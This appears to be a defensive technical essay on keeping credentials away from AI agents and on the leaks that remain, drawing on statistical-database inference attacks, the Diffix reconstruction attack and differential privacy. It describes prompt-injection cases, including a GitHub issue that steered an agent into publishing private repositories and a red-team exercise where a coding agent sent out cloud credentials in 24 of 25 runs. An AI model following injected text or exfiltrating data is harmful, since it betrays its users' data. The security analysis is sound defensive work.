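# Leaks and harm from AI agents that receive only results and never the secrets

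## How an agent uses a password it never sees, and what that leaves open

Secret isolation keeps passwords, keys and access tokens where an AI agent, and any code it runs, cannot read them. When the agent requests something from a service, a separate component attaches the secret and makes the call, and the agent receives the result. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer agent services that work this way. Secret isolation removes the well-documented danger of someone stealing the secret itself, but other dangers remain. An attacker who can manipulate the agent may still be able to make it fetch data or carry out actions without having the password.

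### Agents, tool calls and prompt injection

A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing tool calls and reading the results. A tool call is a request that other software carries out, such as running a database query or sending an email. The software around the model, called the harness, passes each request to the right tool and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model then chooses another call, or stops and answers. "Result" here means whatever comes back, including error messages and refusals, because the model reads those too.

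Suppose a company connects an agent to its customer records and a mailbox, and asks which customers have waited more than a week for a refund. The agent queries the records, gets an error message because it misspelled a field, corrects the query, reads the resulting list and drafts an email to a manager. Many agents connect to tools and data through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A program that offers tools through MCP is called an MCP server.

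The loop is vulnerable because instructions and data reach the model in the same form. In prompt injection, an attacker gets text in front of a model that the model then follows as an instruction. In the refund example, the attacker could be a customer who puts the text in a complaint that the agent has to read. Coding agents are exposed in the same way. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) lists issue reports, the titles of proposed code changes and the source code of borrowed software among the untrusted material they ordinarily read. An agent is compromised when an attacker steers its choices, through prompt injection or any other means. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) notes that no published defense fully prevents prompt injection, so it is prudent to ask what a compromised agent can reach.

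### One request, from the model to the vault and back

In many systems the agent can reach the keys. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, finds that many agent frameworks still guide developers to keep keys in unencrypted environment variables, which are named values that programs running alongside the agent can read. *Scaling Managed Agents*, an Anthropic engineering article of April 2026, describes a similar weakness in the first design of Managed Agents, the company's hosted service for running agents on long tasks. Code written by Claude, Anthropic's model, ran in the same container as the credentials, so a prompt injection "only had to convince Claude to read its own environment."

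In the later design, the harness runs in a different place from the sandbox, a closed environment where Claude runs code and edits files. The harness treats the sandbox as one tool among several. Every tool takes a name and an input and returns a string of text, an interface Anthropic writes as `execute(name, input) → string`.

To let the agent run the refund query, the company would first put an access token for its records system into a vault, a store outside the sandbox. The vault files the token under the address of the MCP server it belongs to. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults*, the current documentation, says the token is write-only, meaning that the company can replace it but no request to the vault returns it. When the company opens a session for the agent, it names the vault, and the token stays there. Claude then requests the tool by name, with the query as input. The request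 goes to a proxy, a go-between program, together with a second token that only identifies the session. The proxy uses this session token to fetch the matching credential from the vault, then calls the records system. The records system receives an ordinary request with a valid credential and returns an answer, which reaches Claude as text without the model or the harness ever holding the credential.

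Many programs inside the sandbox expect to find a key in an environment variable, so they need a different arrangement. The sandbox holds a placeholder, a meaningless string that stands in for the key. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* explains that the service attaches the real key at the network boundary, and only to requests for domains that the customer has allowed. OpenAI documents almost the same mechanism for its agents. A program that prints the variable in OpenAI's sandbox gets the placeholder, and the customer fills in two lists, one of hosts that the sandbox may contact and one of hosts to which the proxy may send the secret.

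A credential broker holds credentials and attaches them to an agent's outgoing requests, and people have begun to write specifications for it. Hartman (2026) submitted one, *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)*, in March 2026 to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. It is an Internet-Draft by one person, has no formal standing, and was due to lapse on 30 September 2026, so it shows interest more than agreement. Hartman counts more than 20 individual IETF submissions on the identity and authorization of agents in *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*. Sweeney posted a draft in July 2026 that also aims to keep the underlying access tokens away from agents.

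In the March draft, Hartman prefers as the default a broker that issues the agent a narrow token, valid for seconds or minutes. The agent uses the token directly, so it briefly holds a real credential. Hartman credits a proxy like Anthropic's with the strongest isolation but lists three drawbacks: every call takes two network hops, the proxy is a single point of failure, and it has to handle the request format of every service behind it. The discussion below covers this stricter arrangement, in which the agent receives only results.

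### Why isolation is worth having

Most of these secrets are bearer tokens. *RFC 6750* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the standard for using them, defines a bearer token as one that any party in possession of it can use. The service does not check who the holder is or how they got the token, so a stolen token works from any machine, for everything it permits, until it expires or somebody revokes it.

For example, in August 2025 intruders stole tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chat agent sold by the company Salesloft, and used them to enter Drift customers' accounts at Salesforce, a service for storing customer records. They did not exploit any vulnerability in Salesforce itself. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's account of the case, later extended its warning to every token stored in or connected to Drift. The Hacker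 News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations. According to Krebs on Security (2025), the intruders were active from 8 August until at least 18 August. The tokens stayed valid all that time, up to 20 August, when Salesloft asked its customers to reconnect the software, which invalidates the old tokens.

Arghire (2026), in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*, reported in November 2026 that hackers were harvesting access tokens for AI services. Long-lived credentials are also common. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens.

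Secret isolation limits what an attacker gains by compromising an agent. In the healthcare deployment that *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes, the attacker gets access to the proxy interface but not to the raw credentials. The attacker cannot move the proxy to another machine, and every request has to pass through a component that the defender controls. That component can limit the rate, size and destination of requests. The defender can also cut the agent off in one place, without having to find every copy of a key.

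Perhaps the best argument for keeping secrets out of an agent's reach is that the protection does not depend on the model's judgment. In February 2026, in a controlled exercise, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into starting the company's coding agent with a prompt that looked like routine work but included an instruction to send a file of cloud credentials to an outside address. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, defenses that look for suspicious text had nothing unusual to detect. If the credentials had been out of the agent's reach, it could not have sent them. Narrower permissions also help, but Anthropic points out that a narrow token relies on an assumption about what the model cannot do with it, and that such assumptions become outdated as models improve.

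Some direct evidence shows that isolation can work as described. In September 2026, Kenney and colleagues tested a commercial vault with 16 probes, all of which came out as the designers intended. A call to the code-hosting service GitHub succeeded, and the credential did not appear in the environment variables, the file locations they checked, the request as the calling program saw it, or requests to unrelated addresses. However, the testers work for the vault's vendor, the sample is small, and they did not try redirected requests or a compromised destination. The test is a useful check that the mechanism functions, but it gives no estimate of how often such vaults fail.

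The risk of gathering many secrets in one broker deserves more weight than it usually gets. In March 2026 attackers compromised LiteLLM, a gateway that holds keys to dozens of AI services for thousands of companies, in a campaign that affected about 500,000 corporate identities, according to the estimate Hartman gives. Hartman uses the incident to argue for brokers, since LiteLLM held long-lived keys together with broad access. But a broker also has to hold real credentials or be able to fetch them, and the draft's own threat analysis rates a compromise of that component as critical. Moving secrets from many weakly guarded places to one is usually still worthwhile, but somebody has to guard that place well.

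### What a compromised agent can still do

Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) observe in *CapSeal*, a design for a broker of this kind, that an agent that holds a key can both use it and reveal it. Isolation keeps the agent from revealing the key, but the agent must still be able to use it to do its work.

Kenney and colleagues scored eight threats before and after the introduction of a vault, on a scale that runs to 25. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4. Prompt injection fell only from 25 to 12, and a connection with more permissions than it needs fell from 20 to 15, because a valid token with write permission can still be used to write. The scores are the testers' own judgments, not measurements, but their order follows from the design. The vault does most against threats to the key and least against threats that work through the key's legitimate use. Threats of the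 second type come in three kinds, which call for different defenses.

**Results can reveal more than anyone intended.** In the simplest case, the result contains a secret. For example, a program may use a stored key to get a new session token from a service. Anthropic warns that its proxy replaces placeholders only in outgoing requests, so a token in the reply reaches the sandbox unredacted. More often, no single answer contains the protected fact. An agent can still deduce it from answers that do not state it (inference), or combine individually harmless answers into something sensitive (aggregation). An agent that may not see salaries, but may ask whether a salary is above a given figure, can find the salary by repeating the question with different figures.

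An answer with *m* possible values carries at most log₂(*m*) bits of information on average, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit. A series of *n* yes-or-no answers can come out in 2ⁿ different ways, so it can distinguish at most 2ⁿ possibilities. If each question splits the remaining candidates in half, 20 answers are enough to single out one record among 2²⁰, or 1,048,576.

The bound is an average, and a lucky guess can beat it. A "yes" to "Is it record 7?" ends the search at once, although with a million candidates that will almost never happen. Refusals also carry information. If the system can answer yes, no or "not permitted", each answer can carry up to about 1.58 bits, and 20 answers can distinguish nearly 3.5 billion cases. For tools that return free-text strings, the bound is so high that it hardly constrains anything. A reply of 100 characters, drawn from an alphabet of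 64, can carry 600 bits, thirty times the number needed to pick out one record in a million. The number of bits also doesn't indicate how much a leak matters, since a single bit can reveal whether a named employee has a certain illness.

**Data can leave by a permitted route.** An agent that can send email, post comments or call outside services can exfiltrate data, or move it to someone not entitled to it, without a stolen key. The usual defense is an allowlist of the network destinations a system may contact. After files left Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, through an approved address, the company came to see that approving a destination also grants use of every function it offers, including any that accept uploads.

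Ganesan summarizes a similar case from 2025. Someone planted a malicious issue report in a public code repository on GitHub. An agent read it, then read its user's private repositories and published their contents in a public proposal for a code change. Ganesan traces the damage to a single token that covered every repository the user could reach. A narrower token would have limited the damage, but hiding the token from the agent would not have, because the attacker never needed to see it. Such a leak is also hard to find afterwards. Anthropic notes that once a poisoned result has steered an agent, the log shows only a successful, authorized call.

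**Authorized actions can do harm.** If the system's access rules let the refund agent issue refunds, it can issue one to the wrong person, and an agent allowed to delete old records can delete current ones. Such actions can be serious even if no confidential data leaks. Computer scientists call a program a confused deputy when someone who lacks its authority gets it to use that authority for them. Meta's account-recovery assistant, which sent reset links to strangers, is a recent example. Hartman argues that agents are especially prone to this because instructions in ordinary language, which an attacker can supply, shape what they do.

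A broker can reduce the harm if it also restricts permissions. In Hartman's worked example, an agent needs four services to do its job, and an attacker takes it over just after it has received permission to read performance data from one of them. Because of the broker, the attacker gets only a read-only token that expires in under a minute, rather than access to all four services. The example is favorable because the permission in force at that moment is harmless. If the agent had been about to change a production system, the attacker would have had up to a minute to change it. The broker would still have to recognize a later request as illegitimate even when it comes from the right agent and asks for something within that agent's normal work.

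Banks faced a version of this problem long before language models existed. To protect customers' PINs, they adopted hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices that hold cryptographic keys and perform operations with them on request (Anderson, Bond and colleagues, 2005, *Cryptographic processors*). The software around the device could send it commands and read its replies, but the device never released the keys. *API-Level Attacks on Embedded Systems* (Bond and Anderson, 2001) showed that an attacker could still obtain results that broke the device's security policy, without opening the casing, by sending valid commands in a sequence the designers had not expected. Bond and Anderson thought resistant designs would be difficult to achieve, because a typical device needs several dozen commands and tends to acquire more. The designer has to consider what the commands permit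 in combination, even though each may be reasonable alone.

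## Statistical databases that answered only in totals

Designers of statistical databases had the same trouble with questions that Bond and Anderson found with bank hardware commands two decades later. A statistical database holds records about individuals but gives its users only counts, sums, averages and similar figures for groups. For example, a hospital might let doctors open patients' files but give researchers only totals from the same records. Adam and Wortmann (1989), in *Security-Control Methods for Statistical Databases*, call a person who misuses this kind of access a "snooper". The snooper is an authorized user who asks only permitted questions, and an attacker who steers an agent is in much the same position.

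Totals can expose people even without a clever attack. Adam and Wortmann repeat a report that in 1963 the US Census Bureau gave the American Medical Association a statistical list of 188 doctors in Illinois. The bureau had divided the list by specialty, area and more than two dozen other categories, which made it fine enough for a reader to identify individual doctors.

### The size rule

*The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) illustrates the problem using an invented college with 12 employees. Someone who knows that an employee called Dodd is a female computer science professor asks how many female computer science professors there are. The answer is 1, so Dodd is the only one. They then ask how many female computer science professors earn $15,000. The answer is again 1, so they know Dodd's salary. An answer of 0 would have told them that Dodd does not earn $15,000.

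The obvious remedy is to refuse questions about very small groups. The records that match a question are its query set, and the database can be set to answer only if this set has at least *k* members. The size of the query set also needs an upper limit, because the difference between two large groups' totals can reveal one person's salary. The total of all salaries at the college is $194,000, the total for everyone except female computer science professors is $179,000, and the difference is Dodd's salary. The full rule for a database of *n* records is therefore to answer only if the query set has between *k* and *n* − *k* members.

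### Trackers

A tracker is a group that an asker adds to a query that covers too few people to be allowed, making it large enough for the database to answer. The asker then subtracts the added group's contribution from the total.

Jan Schlörer had already described the individual tracker, which works for one person at a time. Suppose the college sets *k* at 2, so it answers only about groups of 2 to 10 people. The asker splits what they know about Dodd into two parts, "woman" and "computer science professor". They ask for the total salary of all women, which is $90,000 for five people, and then for the total salary of women who are not computer science professors, which is $75,000 for four people. The database answers both questions, and the difference is Dodd's salary, $15,000.

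Denning and colleagues added the general tracker, a single group *T* that works for everyone in the database and requires no prior knowledge of anyone in it. If *C* is the forbidden group, then

count(*C*) = count(*C* or *T*) + count(*C* or not *T*) − *n*.

Everyone belongs either to *T* or to its complement, so the two counts on the right together include every person once and the members of *C* a second time. Subtracting *n* leaves the size of *C*.

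A database of 100 people with *k* = 5 answers only about groups of 5 to 95. Suppose *T* is a group of 50 and *C* is one person in *T*. The group "*C* or *T*" has 50 members and "*C* or not *T*" has 51, so both questions are permitted. Only *C* is in both groups, so adding their sizes and subtracting the size of the database counts *C* alone (50 + 51 − 100 = 1). The asker can find *C*'s salary the same way, by adding the two groups' total salaries and subtracting the total for the whole database. If the database refuses to give that total directly, the asker can add the totals for *T* and for everyone outside *T*.

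A general tracker *T* is any group with between 2*k* and *n* − 2*k* members. A forbidden group of fewer than *k* people can therefore be added to *T* or to its complement without going outside the permitted range. In the example, any group of 10 to 90 people will do. No such group can exist if *k* is more than a quarter of *n*. Below that limit, Denning and colleagues proved that one always exists if the records fall into at least 2*k* + 1 distinguishable classes. With *k* = 5, eleven different ages among the 100 people would be enough. Many databases with fewer classes have one too.

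Finding a tracker is usually easy. Denning and colleagues cite Schlörer's calculation that often more than 99% of the possible query sets were trackers, so an asker could find one by guessing. The calculation assumes that every value in a category is equally common, and nobody had yet made a definitive study of real databases. But the permitted range for *T* is so wide when *k* is small that the conclusion hardly depends on the exact percentage.

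Raising *k* does not help much. Denning and colleagues found that a pair of trackers, one inside the other, can work until *k* reaches a third of *n*. In a database of 100 people, the attack can still succeed when the system answers only about groups of 33 to 67. Individual trackers usually exist even beyond that point, and the database would become useless for statistics before the rule was strict enough to stop them. Denning and colleagues concluded that a database cannot keep individual records completely secret and also give exact statistics for any subset a user chooses.

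### Limits on overlap, and audits

Tracker questions cover many of the same people, so one defense was to limit how many records any two of a user's questions could have in common. Adam and Wortmann report that Dobkin, Jones and Lipton showed in 1979 that if every question covers at least *K* people and no two questions share more than *r* of them, an attack needs at least 1 + (*K* − 1)/*r* questions. With groups of at least 100 people and an overlap of at most 10, the minimum is 11 questions, which is unlikely to deter an attacker.

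A small case shows why limited overlap is not enough. Five employees earn $30,000, $40,000, $50,000, $60,000 and $70,000. An asker who does not know these figures requests four totals:

- employees 1 and 2: $70,000
- employees 3 and 4: $110,000
- employees 1, 3 and 5: $150,000
- employees 2, 4 and 5: $170,000

No two of these groups share more than one person. The last two totals add up to $320,000 and include employee 5 twice and everyone else once. Subtracting the first two totals leaves $140,000, which is twice employee 5's salary. Adam and Wortmann give the same four equations in general form and add that the user has to know exactly who is in each group. They thought users would rarely know this in practice.

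Overlap limits also prevent ordinary research. A database that has released the average salary of all employees could no longer release the average for women, because every woman is in both groups. For this reason, Denning and Schlörer (1983), in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases*, dismissed the method as having "no practical interest."

An audit is more selective. The system records each user's questions and refuses a new one only if its answer, combined with earlier answers, would reveal a protected value. Chin and Özsoyoğlu developed such a method for sums, called the audit expert. It stores the questions as a table with one column for each person and one row for each independent total the user has received. The system then checks whether combining a new question with the stored rows can produce a row with only one nonzero entry. If so, the answer would reveal that person's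 value, and the system refuses. In the example above, it would answer the first three questions and refuse the fourth.

The work for each question grows with the square of the number of records, so Denning and Schlörer thought the audit expert might be practical for small databases. It catches only exact disclosure, so an asker may still learn that a salary lies within a narrow range. The order of the questions also matters, because answering a trivial question early can block an important one later. Audits can also run after the questions have been answered, but Shmatikov points out in his lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, that they then detect a breach only after it has happened.

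### When a refusal gives the answer

An audit can leak information through its refusals. Suppose a user learns that the highest salary among four people is $90,000, then asks for the highest salary among the first three. If that is also $90,000, the answer does not reveal what the fourth person earns, so the system gives it. If it is lower, answering would reveal that the fourth person earns $90,000, so the system refuses. A user who knows how the audit works can therefore deduce the fourth person's salary from the refusal.

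Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005), in *Simulatable auditing*, dealt with this by having the system decide whether to refuse without looking at the true answer to the new question. A simulatable audit uses only the new question and the earlier questions and answers. The asker has the same information and could work out the decision alone, so they learn nothing new from a refusal, but the system has to refuse more often. In the salary example it must refuse the second question in both cases, because one of the possible answers would expose somebody. The three researchers published a journal version in 2013 under the title *Denials leak information*.

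The audit expert mostly avoids this problem. It checks who is in each group and ignores the amounts, so its refusals reveal nothing about salaries to someone who already knows the groups' members. Maxima and minima are harder to audit because whether an answer is dangerous depends on the answer itself. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat*, a later paper, proposes an audit for mixtures of sums, maxima, minima and other statistics that is meant to avoid the leak. Even the simple size rule leaks a little. If the database refuses to count the employees with a certain illness, the asker learns that the number is either very small or very large, and can usually tell which.

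### Answers from random samples

All the attacks so far depend on the asker deciding exactly which records go into an answer. Dorothy Denning (1980), in *Secure Statistical Databases with Random Sample Queries*, proposed taking that control away. When a record matches a question, the system includes it in the calculation only with probability *p*. The choice depends on the record and on the wording of the question, so repeating a question gives the same sample and the same answer.

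For a group of *m* people, the typical relative error in the reported frequency is √((1 − *p*)/(*pm*)). With *p* = 0.5 and 100 people, the error is 10%. With *p* = 0.9375 and about 670 people, it is 1%. Researchers who study large groups lose little accuracy, but a tracker becomes almost useless because it finds a small number by subtracting large ones. In 50 + 51 − 100 = 1, an error of one person in the first figure changes the result to 0 or 2. Denning tried random tracker attacks on simulated databases of 100 to 1,000 records, with *p* = 0.9375. On average, the estimated frequencies were off by 2.2 to 7.6 times the true value.

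The method has two weaknesses. If *p* is high, a sample of a very small group will probably contain the whole group, so Denning recommended keeping a minimum group size as well. An asker can also reword the same question many times and average the answers. Adding "or male and pregnant" brings in no new people but makes the system draw a new sample, and the average of many such answers approaches the true value. Denning calculated that finding the size of a group of 100 people to within one person would take about 1,500 differently worded questions with *p* = 0.5, but only about 100 with *p* = 0.9375.

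The system can defeat rewording by making the sample depend on which records match instead of on the wording. The asker can still divide the group, for example by asking about women under 20 and women of 20 or over, adding the answers, and repeating this with other divisions. Denning thought this took too many questions to do by hand, but warned that a computer might generate them systematically. An agent that calls a database tool in a loop can do that, so the method needs a limit on the number of questions much more now than in 1980.

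### What the field concluded

Denning and Schlörer wrote in 1983 that most studies until the late 1970s had produced negative results, and that every conceivable control had seemed easy to get around, too restrictive or too demanding to compute. They were more hopeful about combining controls. The size rule was "easily subverted" on its own, but it took little computation and was useful alongside other controls. They suggested using it with small changes to the answers and a limit on how finely a user may divide the data. For example, if a user asks for a breakdown by department, sex and degree, the system can multiply the number of possible values for each to get the number of cells, and refuse if the average cell would hold too few people. In data from 27 databases, the risk that a cell would isolate one person was about 1% when cells held an average of 17 records.

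Denning and Schlörer also reconsidered the language in which users ask questions. In 1979 Denning and colleagues had seen little promise in restricting it, since users can build complicated totals by adding and subtracting simple ones. Denning and Schlörer accepted that users can do this, but argued that if users can join conditions only with "and", the system can analyze their questions more easily and so can safely release more figures and more accurate ones. I find no contradiction, because a narrow language can make other protections easier to apply even though it does not protect the data by itself.

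Adam and Wortmann compared the methods again in 1989 and found that none prevented both exact disclosure and good estimates of confidential values. They agreed with the statistician Tore Dalenius that trying to eliminate disclosure was unrealistic, since it might require eliminating the statistics. They thought a better aim was to prevent exact disclosure and make accurate estimates hard to obtain. For databases that change while people are using them, they favored methods that alter the data or the answers, such as adding noise.

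### Who is asking, and with whom

Each rule also relies on assumptions about the people who ask:

| Rule | What it assumes about an asker | What happens if askers share answers |
|---|---|---|
| Size limits | They will not add and subtract answers | Little changes, since one asker is enough |
| Overlap limits | The system can recognize them and remember their questions | Each can stay within the limit while the group exceeds it |
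| Audits, including simulatable ones | The same, and the system knows what they have learned elsewhere | Separate histories miss the combined disclosure |
| Random samples | They cannot ask enough different questions to average out the error | They can divide the questions among themselves |

Outside knowledge is hard to guard against even when only one person queries the database. If a database releases the total salary of two people, either of them can subtract their own and learn the other's. Adam and Wortmann observed that a control works better the more it accounts for what each user already knows, but a system has no reliable way to find that out.

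An audit could handle collusion by treating all users as one and keeping a single history, but one person's questions would then block answers that somebody else needs. Adam and Wortmann considered it infeasible for an audit to account for collusion, although they thought it too early to abandon auditing. A company that audits its agents' queries has to make a similar choice, because an attacker might spread questions over several sessions or agents that each look harmless.

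The protection from partitioning depends much less on who is asking. The system sorts the records into fixed blocks of two or more people and answers only about whole blocks, so askers can't isolate anyone within a block even by combining their answers. Outside knowledge can still help an attacker, particularly if the blocks are small, and so can watching the totals as records enter or leave the database. Partitioning also loses a lot of detail, because people who would be alone in their block have to be merged with others, and Schlörer found many such people in real databases. Adam and Wortmann put the loss at more than half of the information in some sparse databases.

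## Adding noise to the answers: the reconstruction theorem and its tests

Adding noise, one of the methods Adam and Wortmann favored, means changing each answer by a small random amount. Like Denning's random samples, this makes trackers unreliable, but it protects people only if the errors are large enough. Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing information while preserving privacy*, proved that if a system answers many questions with errors below a certain size, an asker can recover nearly the whole database, no matter how the system chooses the errors.

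### Why small errors give the records away

The database in the theorem is a column of *n* bits, one for each person. A person's bit is 1 if they have a sensitive property, such as an illness, and 0 if they don't. The attacker can choose any group of people and ask how many have a 1. The system returns the count with an error that never exceeds a fixed limit. Reconstruction means producing a list of *n* bits that is right for all but a small fraction of the people.

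Dinur and Nissim showed that an attacker can do this if the limit on the error is much smaller than √*n*. The number of questions and the computing time grow moderately with the size of the database, so the attack is feasible. For 10,000 records, √*n* is 100. The theorem describes what happens as databases grow, so 100 is a rough guide, not an exact boundary between safe and unsafe.

The proof works because a badly wrong list can't match the answers to many random questions. Suppose a candidate list is wrong about 1,600 of the 10,000 people, and the attacker asks for the count in a random half of the database. About 800 of the wrong entries fall in that half. Some wrongly add 1 to the candidate's count and others wrongly subtract 1, so they partly cancel, but the count typically still differs from the true one by about √1,600/2 = 20. If the system's errors never exceed 5, a candidate whose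 count is off by more than 10 can't be right. One random question therefore rules out this candidate more often than not.

There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible lists. With these figures, each random question removes more than half of the remaining lists that have 1,600 or more mistakes, so about 8,000 questions are enough to remove them all. The attacker can avoid checking the lists one by one by letting the entries take any value between 0 and 1. The search then becomes a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly, and the attacker rounds the solution to zeros and ones.

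Errors of 100 would prevent this. A list made by tossing coins is wrong about some 5,000 people, yet the count it gives is typically off by only about 35, so the attacker could not tell it from the true list. A researcher can easily accept an error of 100 in a count of 5,000, but the same error makes a count of 50 worthless.

The other defence is to answer fewer questions. Dwork and Nissim, in *Privacy-Preserving Datamining on Vertically Partitioned Databases*, interpret the theorem to mean that either the number of questions stays well below the number of records, or the noise has to be so large that the database becomes almost useless. They thought limiting the number of questions was becoming realistic because databases were growing. Someone who studies ten million records may need only a few hundred statistics.

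### The attack on Diffix

Diffix, a commercial product from Aircloak, stood between an analyst and a database and returned only noisy counts. Aircloak promised that analysts could ask unlimited questions and still get answers with small errors. Cohen and Nissim (2018), in *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, tested Diffix during a public challenge that Aircloak ran from December 2017 to May 2018, with prizes of up to $5,000. Aircloak said the French data protection authority had evaluated Diffix and found that it delivered the anonymity European law requires.

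Diffix's designers had anticipated several older attacks. As in Denning's method, the noise depended on the question's wording and the matching records, so repeating a question didn't help. Each extra condition added another layer of noise. Diffix also suppressed small counts, altered extreme values, banned "or" and restricted arithmetic, which made rewording harder.

These rules made the random groups in the theorem hard to specify, because listing the members of a random group takes many conditions and each condition would have added noise. Cohen and Nissim found that a short calculation on the customers' identification numbers could select groups that were random enough.

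They attacked a table of 827 real loans from a Czech bank to learn which loans had a particular status, knowing only the identification numbers. For one range of numbers, which contained 73 loans, they asked 3,500 questions and received answers with a typical error (standard deviation) of 4. The linear program correctly recovered the status of all 73 loans. It also recovered every loan's status in three other ranges, with 110, 130 and 142 loans.

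The square root of 73 is about 8.5, so an error of 4 is not "much smaller" than √*n*. The attack worked anyway because the errors were random and there were 48 questions per loan, so most of the noise cancelled out. In simulations with 100 records and the same noise, Cohen and Nissim reached 95% accuracy after about 1,150 questions and 99% after about 2,050. Each linear program took less than four seconds on a laptop.

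Having to know the identification numbers beforehand was a limitation, but perhaps not a large one. In another simulation, the same method searched 100 possible numbers for the ones in use. It found 11 of the 12 and reported none that were not in use.

Aircloak confirmed that the attack had achieved the best possible score under the challenge's rules. In August 2018 it reported that two teams had succeeded and that it had implemented fixes for both attacks. Cohen and Nissim had not examined the new restrictions when they published.

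According to *Diffix Elm* (2022), which describes a later version, an asker can no longer specify which people an answer may include. The paper still lists a variant of the attack that works if the table has a text column of largely random values, such as long random identifiers, and the attacker already knows all of those values. This kind of fix makes the attack much harder, but it relies on the designers finding every function that can pick out a random-looking group, because the theorem doesn't depend on how the attacker selects the groups.

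### The 2010 census

The US Census Bureau tried to reconstruct individual records from its own 2010 census tables. An attacker could not choose which statistics the tables contained, but the Bureau had published a very large number of them. Each table limits what the underlying records can be. Suppose the tables for a block with three residents, two women and a man, give an average age of 40, an average age of 35 for the women, and an age of 40 for the older woman. The three ages add up to 120 and the women's to 70, so the man is 50 and the younger woman is 30.

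The Bureau used the published tables to reconstruct the sex, age, race and ethnicity of the people in each census block. It then matched these records to a list of names and addresses. The Bureau called each match a putative re-identification and counted it as confirmed if it agreed with the confidential census record. The blog post *shots taken shots returned regarding the census motivation for using differential privacy* (2021) gives the results for an attacker who has the Bureau's own list, the most accurate one possible. Of the 238 million putative matches, about 180 million were confirmed, which is 58% of the population. John Abowd, the Bureau's chief scientist, called the results "conclusive, indisputable, and alarming."

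Ruggles and Van Riper, who study population data, objected that the Bureau had not checked how many matches chance alone would produce. They compared this to a clinical trial without a control group. They generated random people from national statistics and concluded that most of the reported matches would be expected by chance. A block with many residents will often contain, say, a woman of 34, so a randomly generated record of one would often match. Ruggles also argued that an investigator would give up on the reconstructed records after realizing that most of them were wrong.

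Other critics questioned different steps. Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, argues that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables and that each one attaches different identities to the records. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* points out that anyone can guess a person's race without any reconstruction by choosing the majority race of their block. The census is supposed to make such information available.

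The Bureau's side replied in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2023), which maintains that an attacker could infer race and ethnicity with high confidence, but only because the respondent had given the Bureau that information. The researchers also applied the 2020 census protections, which add noise, to the 2010 data. This greatly reduced the rate of putative matches and made the attack less precise for vulnerable groups, while the statistics still met the Bureau's quality requirements.

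The critics are right that 58% is a poor measure of the harm, since it includes people whose details an attacker could have guessed from their neighbors'. But guessing the majority race always fails for a person who differs from the rest of the block, and that person may have the most to lose from exposure. An attacker's success with those people is better evidence of a leak than the national total. Muralidhar's objection is also weaker in blocks where the tables allow only one possible set of records. The dispute is therefore more about how many people were at risk than about whether exact tables can expose anyone. Cohen and Nissim report that the Bureau adopted differential privacy in 2020 in large part because it was concerned about reconstruction.

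### Differential privacy

Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced differential privacy in 2006. It limits how much any one record can affect the answers, instead of searching for individual attacks. Dwork, in *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis*, explains that it was designed for a setting where privacy remains difficult even after solving the problems of controlling access to information, its flow and its use. An agent that never sees a password but may query a database is in this setting.

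Take two databases, *D* and *D*′, that differ in one record. A randomized method *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible outputs,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ.

In words, adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most exp(ε), apart from a small allowance δ, which is zero in the strictest version. The factor is about 1.11 for ε = 0.1, 2.72 for ε = 1, and 22,000 for ε = 10.

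Zhang (2026), in *From One Query to Many*, uses these numbers to limit how well an attacker can tell whether a record is in the database. The attacker's rate of correct detections can exceed the rate of false alarms by at most 46 percentage points at ε = 1 and 99.99 points at ε = 10. The same formula gives a limit of 5 points at ε = 0.1.

A common method for counts is to add noise from the Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. One person can change a count by at most 1, and at ε = 0.1 the noise has an average size of 10, which hides the change. Noise of that size leaves a count of 5,000 useful but not a count of 3.

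The guarantee holds no matter what the asker already knows, which the older controls could not offer. It doesn't prevent people from learning general facts. If a study finds that a disease is common in a certain town, readers may suspect that a resident has it, but they would have reached nearly the same conclusion without that resident's record. The same applies to guessing someone's race from the majority in their block.

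The guarantee also depends on the unit that the definition protects. If that unit is one document and a patient has 20 of them, the general bound for the patient is 20 times as large. In Zhang's example, ε = 10 per document guarantees only ε = 200 for such a patient.

The privacy losses from separate answers add up. Each answer at ε = 0.1 can change the odds by a factor of at most exp(0.1), so ten of them can change the odds by at most exp(0.1)¹⁰ = exp(1). Their total ε is therefore at most 1, even if the asker chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. This lets a system set a privacy budget, which *Private Queries with Sigma-Counting* (2025) defines as the largest ε that a database may use to answer queries. When the budget runs out, the system stops answering. If each answer's ε is fixed in advance, the refusal depends only on how much of the budget the asker has used, so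 it reveals nothing about the data.

A budget would have stopped the attack on Diffix. Spreading ε = 1 over 3,500 counts leaves about 0.0003 for each, which requires noise with a scale of 3,500. Tighter accounting that allows a small δ, such as one in a million, reduces the scale to a little over 300, still far more than the 73 loans in the group. The analyst would also lose any useful statistics about those loans, so the system would have to give fewer, more accurate answers.

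### Budgets for agents

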